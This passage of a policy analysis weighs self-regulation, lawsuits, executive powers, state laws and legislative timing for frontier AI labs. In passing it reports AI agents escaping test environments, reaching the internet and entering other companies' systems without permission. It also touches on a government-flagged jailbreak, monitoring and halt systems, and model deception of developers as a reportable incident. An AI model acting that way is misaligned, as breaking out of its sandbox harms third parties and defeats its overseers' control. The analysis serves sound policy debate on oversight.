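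*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether members of the program cleaned up faster than chemical companies that never joined. King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that each plant releases. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

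King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to belong to the program, and that members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that an industry can't easily maintain effective self-regulation without explicit sanctions. A likely explanation is that poor performers could benefit from the program's reputation without paying for improvements.

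Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result using more years of data and a different statistical method. In 2013, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. So the program may have worked well at preventing accidents even though it failed to reduce pollution.

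The difference makes some sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the harm from routine pollution falls mainly on the neighbors. If AI labs behave the same way, self-policing should work best against accidents that embarrass or damage the lab itself, and less well against risks that fall mostly on other people or take years to show.

The comparison isn't perfect. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, so a careless one could go unnoticed. The Accord has only six signatories, so each has more reason to worry about its own reputation.

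The researchers also had federal data to check the program against, and nobody studying AI labs has anything comparable. After Bhopal, Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring plants to report their releases to the government, which had to publish them. The data could show that the program was failing even if the association's brochures presented it as a success. Without the law, the researchers would have had to rely mostly on the brochures.

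### What went wrong in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and Modal Labs was the first of several incidents in which a model got out of a test and reached other people's systems. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered outside systems without permission. It had added a fourth by September. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also gone beyond its test environment.

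Anthropic's three cases amount to roughly one in every 47,000 runs. That is a low rate, and the company deserves credit for looking. But it found the cases by reviewing old records, so nobody there had recognized them when they happened. Labs also run so many tests that even a very rare failure will happen occasionally.

Only three of the six signatories had made any of these disclosures when they signed the Accord. The others may have had no such incidents, searched for them less thoroughly, or not reported them. Unless all labs have the same duty to report, those that disclose the most can look the most dangerous.

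On September 29, the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about the security of their models months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary, the Times saw company emails in which executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without the proper security checks. Leaked emails rarely give a full account of a decision, and staff at a large company raise many concerns that come to nothing. But if the report is right, some people at OpenAI had the knowledge that Johnson credits the labs with, and executives overruled them.

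The Accord's second layer should help with this problem, since it calls for a team to check the controls and see that the company fixes what is wrong. But that depends on whether executives can overrule the team to meet a launch date, and whether its members feel free to speak.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

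The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the investigation is OpenAI's own. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Talking to METR could have been part of the job, and a particular message could still have broken a rule about what to share. Any company that gives evaluators access has to keep some information secret, including its users' personal data and security details a thief would want.

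Even on OpenAI's account, though, the dismissals are a problem for the Accord. An outside auditor knows mostly what the staff choose to reveal. Three people have lost their jobs in a dispute that, by at least one account, concerned contact with an evaluator. Their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell the next one. A lab could reassure its staff by stating in writing what they may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

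The law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

### Was this self-policing at work?

Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and there is a reasonable case that the events of 2026 support him. The labs disclosed the break-ins themselves, though no federal frontier safety law required it, and they changed how they worked afterward. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says its frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its monitoring system also caught the September escape within minutes, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been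 causing trouble for weeks. The incidents were too different for a strict comparison of the times, but OpenAI seems to have learned something.

Penalties could also make matters worse. A lab that expects a fine whenever it admits an accident has a reason not to report the next one, and perhaps not to search its old records for others. Aviation faces the same problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA generally waives its penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. People report far more under this system than they would if they were punished for every report.

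But pilots who use the system still have to follow the FAA's rules, and the waiver is valuable only because the agency could otherwise penalize them. The example therefore supports leniency toward those who report, but not going without rules. Congress could follow it by punishing labs for hiding an incident rather than for having one. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same by requiring a report within 72 hours.

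Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, takes the opposite view from Trump. Duball quotes Pascal as telling NPR that "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between the labs are the only way to reduce the harm. One argument for this view is that the disclosures were less voluntary than they look. When a lab's agents break into another company, the victim may notice, so the lab can't count on keeping the break-in secret. The reported warnings inside OpenAI were easier to hide, and they came out only because someone showed emails to a newspaper.

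A law might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, and Boeing had a regulator with full legal powers when the 737 MAX crashed. A law would have made the most difference earlier, if executives were choosing between a faster schedule and a more secure test. Worried staff could have cited a binding rule on internal testing in their emails instead of relying on their own opinion, and executives would have had more reason to consider those emails carefully.

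On balance, the labs that made these disclosures deserve credit, especially Anthropic, which went looking for its own failures. The disclosures are weaker evidence for self-policing as a policy, because they can't show how often a lab finds a problem and keeps quiet. Only a reporting duty that applies to every lab could produce that information. California's SB 53 is a start. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state is due to begin publishing anonymous summaries in 2027. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident mainly when it causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Several of the incidents that led to the Accord might not have qualified.

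## Can lawsuits and existing government powers do the work of new rules?

Congress has passed no frontier safety law, but a careless lab can still face a lawsuit, an order from a federal agency or a fine from a state. Johnson, Trump and Sacks have argued that existing law disciplines the labs, and Sacks prefers lawsuits to any approval process. Existing law works fairly well when a product visibly hurts a user, but much less well when a model escapes from a test or when a disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it.

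### What an injured person has to prove

A person who sues a company for negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that its carelessness caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A dangerous design or a missing warning can count as a defect.

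These rules developed around physical goods, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to make for a chatbot, because its words result from its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling.

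Product liability fits the accidents of 2026 even less well. It generally covers products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but many courts won't compensate a purely financial loss unless the carelessness also injured someone or damaged property.

Causation is also hard to prove. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, brought seven claims, including negligence and strict liability over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. A jury would have to decide what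 would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

If someone uses a model to attack other people, the plaintiff must also explain why the lab should pay for another person's crime. Elizabeth Mall faces this problem in *Mall v. OpenAI* (2026), a federal case in which she alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" a user's attack. Courts traditionally hold only the criminal responsible unless the company should have foreseen the crime. A lab's safety tests could help a plaintiff, since they may show that the lab knew its model was useful to attackers, but this also gives the lab a reason to test less.

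Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, think courts aren't ready for AI liability cases because nobody yet knows what reasonable safety standards for AI would be. They warn that holding the first carmakers to undefined safety standards might have resulted in "no cars at all". Investigators can usually tell whether the brakes or the driver caused a car accident, but after an attack involving AI, there may be no record of what the attacker asked the model. Ball and Rozenshtein would therefore presume that users are responsible for what they do with a model, unless a plaintiff proves otherwise.

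The history of cars gives them only limited support. In 1916 New York's highest court ruled in *MacPherson v. Buick* that Buick could be liable to a driver whose wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. There were no federal safety standards at the time, and the industry kept growing after the ruling. But 50 years of lawsuits did not make cars safe enough to satisfy Congress, which ordered federal standards in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

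### The cases against AI companies

Most of the well-known American suits over AI safety concern chatbots and the people who use them. On October 13 and 14, 2026, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight came from state attorneys general, who shared outside lawyers and much of their text. Four came from individuals represented by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which had already helped file a dozen others. The last was a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, while California is handling many of the individual cases together.

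The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They cite, among other evidence, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This is a clever use of existing law, because a state can generally sue over a misleading claim without proving that a chatbot is a product or that it caused a particular death. A voluntary commitment gains some legal force once a company uses it to reassure customers. That risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer commitments.

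The states also complain about agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's own disclosure about Hugging Face. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That claim may show whether a consumer protection law can apply to conduct inside a lab.

Courts are still far from settling when AI labs are liable for harm. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a case proceed over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had used ChatGPT, and the mother he killed. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the reason was procedural, since a parallel case in state court would not resolve all the claims. The ruling didn't settle whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. Plaintiffs also keep bringing new kinds of claims. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes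 a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive.

Still, Sacks can point to companies that changed their products long before any verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the Raine family sued. Character Technologies stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families sued. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause, but they probably helped. In these cases the families knew which product to blame, and the company could afford to fix it.

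### When the loss is larger than the company

Lawsuits give a company less reason to be careful when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $100 million risks causing a loss of $1 billion. If that happens, the firm pays $100 million and goes bankrupt, so it bears at most a tenth of the loss and the victims bear the rest.

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of the disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It reduces the expected loss by 10, so a court would probably call the firm negligent for skipping it. But it reduces the firm's own expected payment only from 2 to 1. An owner interested only in money would skip the precaution, even if every victim won in court.

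Compulsory insurance can help. If the firm had to insure the whole loss, a fair premium would be 20 without the precaution and 10 with it, so the firm would gain by spending 5 on the precaution. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the firm took the precaution, and must be large enough to pay for the loss. Nuclear operators solved part of this problem by sharing the cost of accidents, an arrangement AI labs don't have.

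The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts increase the damages for smaller accidents to cover the part of a disaster's cost that a firm couldn't pay. Suppose careless testing leads to 50 small accidents, each costing 10, for every disaster costing 1,000, and the firm can't pay 900 of that 1,000. If courts added 18 to the damages for each small accident, the firm would pay the 900 in advance, and its total payments would match the harm it could expect to cause. A lab would then have a strong reason to avoid near misses like the one at Hugging Face.

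This is probably the best way to make liability work for catastrophic risks, but courts would struggle to apply it. A jury would need to estimate how many small accidents happen for each disaster, which nobody knows for AI. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If the disaster in the example cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the extra damages for each small accident would be almost 20 times the harm it caused. The Court also doesn't let juries punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case.

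A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could compensate the victims of a $1 billion cyberattack without reaching this limit, although its value might fall sharply afterward. It could not cover the damage from a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Even a lab worth $1 trillion could pay only about 6 percent of that, and no payment could compensate the dead. Sacks's preferred check is therefore weakest for the disasters that the labs cite when they ask for a law.

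### Europe's new liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will let consumers make some claims that are still disputed in American courts. Constantin compared Sacks's preference for product liability with these rules. The directive counts software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a physical device. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

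A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but gets more help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can make the company hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
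- If technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely gets the benefit of the doubt.
- A company doesn't owe less because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage.

The company can try to rebut each presumption, but can't escape liability through its terms of service. The rule about third parties is especially useful against a lab whose model helped a criminal, though the victim must still show that the model was defective.

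The directive has limits that matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A lab can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could protect it when a model surprises everyone. Governments may remove this defense for particular kinds of product. If a liable company goes bankrupt, governments may also compensate its victims from a special fund, preferably without using taxpayers' money.

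In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made negligence claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered AI testing and development, which would address accidents before release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act. Altman had raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

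Kokalari's reply shows why Europe is an awkward example for Sacks. The EU uses lawsuits alongside regulation rather than in place of it, and the two work together because a company that breaks a safety rule becomes easier to sue. Without such a rule, a court has to work out how safe a model should have been.

### How the government came to approve models

The president has powers that work faster than a lawsuit. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing officials to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.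 Trump specified that the order authorized no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof that the accused meant to gain access without permission. It is better suited to a human criminal than to a lab whose agents escaped by accident, so Trump's criminal power over the companies may be less "tremendous" than he suggested.

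Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive technology from going abroad but can also restrict sharing it with foreigners inside the United States. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for everyone.

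The directive did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and officials may have had information they couldn't share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got access back on July 1.

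On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Altman as calling this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider release. The Center argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can't really refuse a government request.

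People with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the program involuntary licensing in practice, and the Cato Institute (2026) warns that the order may have created an "FDA for AI" with obscure standards. The administration finished its framework for the program in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, imagines the White House secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the Democrats.

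The strongest defense of this arrangement is its speed. Commerce acted within a day and reversed itself in less than three weeks, while an agency that had to hold hearings first might have left a dangerous model online. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company that thinks the government has made a mistake has few ways to challenge the decision. The Center wants Congress to keep a temporary power to restrict models, but to add disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

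The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the labs-first position. Johnson would defer to the labs' expertise. But in June, even though Congress had held back from writing rules, officials overruled a lab on the technical question of how dangerous a particular jailbreak was, without publishing a standard or their evidence. Bullock argues that without legislation, national security agencies will keep handling serious risks case by case, with powers that weren't designed for AI.

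These powers also leave gaps. The June order covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. It lets the government look at a model shortly before release, when the lab may have been using it internally for months. Someone who trusts the labs more than the White House could reasonably prefer a narrow statute, because both sides would then know what the government may do.

### State laws and what would replace them

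The states have done more than Congress to set duties in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so an injured person can't sue under it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with higher fines for repeat violations. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules.

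Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Bullock expects these to work badly without federal help, because the labs pay their own auditors and the state has no clear power to write detailed rules about who may audit them. The law requires only that the audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI. New York has more power to write rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could.

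The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it objected to (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warns that the task force's theories may face significant obstacles. In 2023, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states.

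Congress can preempt state laws much more easily, and there is a serious case for doing so. Ball and Rozenshtein point out that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence and that states can't easily hire the experts they would need. Different rules in different states could also slow down companies that serve the whole country. Their main objection to state regulation is that California's legislature could decide how much risk to accept on behalf of Americans who can't vote there, because most of the labs are in the state. They compare AI models to electrical outlets, which don't vary from state to state, and would leave states free to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring.

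Ball and Rozenshtein wrote before any of the three frontier laws existed, when California was considering a stricter bill that its governor later vetoed. The patchwork of state laws they feared has been fairly mild so far. Bullock says the three states' transparency duties are substantially identical, and a lab that meets the strictest version of each duty can probably comply with all three laws.

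Bullock would let Congress replace these laws with stronger federal versions. He objects to the Great American AI Act because it would also remove laws with no federal substitute. The Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop models, and he expects judges to look at what a law does, not how the legislature labels it. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate in that way. By the same reasoning, a child-safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if a company could obey it only by changing how it trained its models.

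Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would be worse for safety than either the present system or a federal law. Labs would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to any state, and the public would depend on lawsuits, voluntary disclosures and the White House's private decisions. Ball and Rozenshtein accept such a gap because they think it would give the country time to debate the right rules. But they wrote in 2024, and Congress has debated since then without passing any.

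Preemption could also weaken the lawsuits that Sacks relies on, because American product liability is mostly state law. Ball and Rozenshtein's proposal would stop states from making developers liable for most misuse by their customers. A federal approval system could have a similar effect, as Sacks fears. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally couldn't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that the FDA had formally approved.

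Congress can reduce this danger by stating that its rules do not block ordinary lawsuits. It did so for cars in 1966, when it said that meeting a federal safety standard would not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. Even so, in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a Honda without an airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection.

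## What does waiting cost, and what does acting early cost?

Johnson wants the labs to act first, but he has never said that Congress should leave them alone for good. Tillis expects some law to follow, so part of their case is about timing. Waiting makes sense if Congress will know much more in a year or two and can still use what it learns. It makes less sense if Congress learns mainly from accidents, or if the labs have by then built their businesses around practices that a law would have to undo.

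### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but can't foresee which harms will matter. Once the harms are obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology as it is, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads. It could hardly have written a good rule about exhaust fumes, and by the time people wanted one, millions needed cars to get to work.

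Amodei applied the dilemma to AI in the June essay that set out Anthropic's policy. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but unclear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law passed then might have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, which gave it a fixed list of requirements for future models. Requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can rewrite such a list much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

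This is a better argument for delay than any Johnson has made, although Amodei now wants a law. He also wanted labs to disclose their safety procedures, tests and accidents first, so that legislators could use that evidence to write precise rules. Unlike Johnson, he thinks the time for those rules has come. He also wanted the law to require the disclosures, which is why Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

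### Have early rules gone out of date?

Johnson's main evidence is that the frontier labs overtook Congress's 2024 reports within two years. Europe is a more serious test because it passed a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to write one during negotiations. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

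The missing chapter supports Johnson. The postponement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EU delayed the duties in large part because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, so the duties were more late than outdated. The EU also passed the amendment in only about eight months, and its separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

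American law has a clearer case of a rule that aged badly. In 1986 Congress required police to get a warrant for email that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but let them obtain older messages without one. Storage was expensive, and Congress assumed that people had abandoned any mail they left on a server for six months. Soon people were keeping years of email online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email of any age, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to write that requirement into law, but the Senate never passed the bill. Congress failed to correct a rule that no House member voted to keep, so Johnson has reason to worry that mistakes in an AI law could also last.

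But a rule written early can still fit what happens later. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill would have required developers to have safeguards in place before training a covered model. They would also have had to report, within 72 hours, any incident in which a model did something nobody had asked for and so raised the risk of a catastrophe. Two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Lawyers could argue over whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe, but the bill's drafters had clearly anticipated this type of accident.

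Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the reasons he gave in June. Still, the comparison suggests that rules last longer when they depend less on current technology. The email law failed because it set a number based on 1986 storage prices. A duty to plan for accidents and report them is much less tied to a particular state of the technology.

### How long would Congress wait?

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that two years ago people knew AI mainly for simple tasks like looking up information and making images. Frontier models now solve complex problems on their own, and have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, but it is the best public measurement of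 the pace of improvement in 2026.

Congress acts fastest after a scandal. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. The main banking law after the financial crisis took 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Regulators then needed more than three years to finish one of that law's best-known rules, which limits banks' trading with their own money. Congress took about 26 months from the first bill to approve funding for American chip factories, though both parties supported the subsidies.

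If the doubled pace continued, the two years Congress might spend on a law would bring as much progress as four years did before. Both sides can use this point. Johnson can argue that a rule drafted at the start would be badly out of date by the time it passed, while Amodei can argue that each year of delay now lets twice as much progress happen without rules. In June, Amodei already thought that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

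Congress might also not act until something terrible happens. Solender observes that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly after crises, and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The Congress elected in 2020 passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, chips and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But a law written in the weeks after an AI disaster would probably be the hasty law that Johnson fears. Congress could reduce that danger by preparing a good bill beforehand, even if it lacks the votes to pass it.

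State laws reduce the harm of waiting for Congress to act. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that the states are setting a de facto national standard, so Congress need not hurry to override them. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and he worries that a dispute over preemption will block a federal bill that members otherwise support. More than 250 state legislators had opposed federal efforts to override their laws. A delay caused by this dispute would not help Congress learn more about AI.

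### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hasty rule has a 50 percent chance of wasting $20 billion, so its expected cost is $10 billion. Waiting a year risks a $200 billion disaster that the rule would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing. If *p* is the chance of that disaster during the year, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $200 billion × *p*, or $60 billion × *p*. The two costs are equal when *p* is one-sixth, so waiting is better only if the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent.

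That is a high chance, about one such disaster every six years. Someone who accepted these numbers and thought a disaster less likely than that should agree with Johnson. But changing one number changes the answer considerably.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the yearly chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 17% |
| The rule is almost sure to be a waste (90%) | 30% |
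| The rule would prevent only 10% of disasters | 50% |
| The rule is a light one that could waste only $5 billion | 4% |
| The wait lasts four years, and the waste is still a single $20 billion | 4% |
| The disaster would cost $2 trillion | 1.7% |

People who disagree about waiting may therefore agree about how likely a disaster is. Johnson mostly talks about heavy rules, such as a moratorium, that could do great damage. The labs talk about disasters so large that even a small chance of one justifies a rule. Neither side has much evidence about what share of disasters a rule would prevent. A reporting duty would impose little burden, but by itself it might prevent few disasters.

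The example also leaves out what Congress might learn by waiting. Suppose an early law would prevent 30 percent of disasters and stay in place for five years, while a law passed a year later would prevent 60 percent. With the early law, the country bears 70 percent of the risk in each of the five years, or 3.5 years of full risk in total. If Congress waits, the country bears all of the risk in the first year and 40 percent in each of the next four, or 2.6 years in total, so waiting is better however likely a disaster is.

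If Congress could replace the early law after one year, however, the total would fall to 2.3, and acting early would again reduce the risk most, though the waste would still be a drawback. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether Congress could replace its first law.

### Laws that are easier to correct

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. Congress could follow this advice by making a law expire after, say, three years unless members vote to renew it, so that a bad rule would lapse rather than stay in force if Congress did nothing.

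A good rule can also lapse because Congress fails to renew it. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired in the fall of 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. Expiry dates probably suit detailed requirements, such as a particular test, better than a basic duty to report accidents.

Congress can also put the duty in the statute and let an agency update the details. In Europe, the Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. But an agency's standards can become as outdated as a statute. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals, mostly from a list compiled in 1968. When it tried to update them together in 1989, a court threw out the new limits because the agency hadn't justified each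 one separately. Most of the 1971 limits were still in force half a century later. An AI agency would need a duty to review its standards at fixed intervals and a legal procedure simple enough for it to finish updating them.

Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that labs use to improve their models, but he now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Such thresholds would still work when better algorithms let labs do more with the same chips, though the agency would have to keep its tests up to date. Parekh points out that if the government could stop a training run, labs would need something close to a license to train, which is a much stricter rule than its place in Amodei's list suggests.

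Sacks would say that temporary rules tend to become permanent, and he has a point. Once auditors earn their living from a rule and large companies have paid to comply with it, both have a reason to defend it. A reporting duty carries less of this risk than a licensing system. It also helps with the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, because Congress learns about harms while they are still small. Congress learns less by waiting if labs can keep their accidents secret.

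### How much of the lead over China would safety rules cost?

In warning that "China will overlap us," Johnson assumes that the United States has a lead and that safety rules would use it up. The United States does have a lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December the Chinese models were still some months behind.

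A rule would reduce that lead more if its delays added up from one model to the next. As a rough illustration, suppose American labs lead by seven months and labs in both countries produce a new generation of models every four months. A test that delays each release by 30 days would cut the lead in released models to six months. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking with later releases, because a lab can work on its next model while testers examine the last one. Requiring a report within 72 hours of an accident would cause almost no delay.

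Amodei's speed limit is different because the lab has to wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. If a 60-day wait lengthened the time between American model generations from four months to six, China would catch up in about 21 months. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted, catching up would take more than five years. These figures assume that the whole wait adds to the time between generations and that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down. If Chinese labs progress partly by copying American models, they would slow down too.

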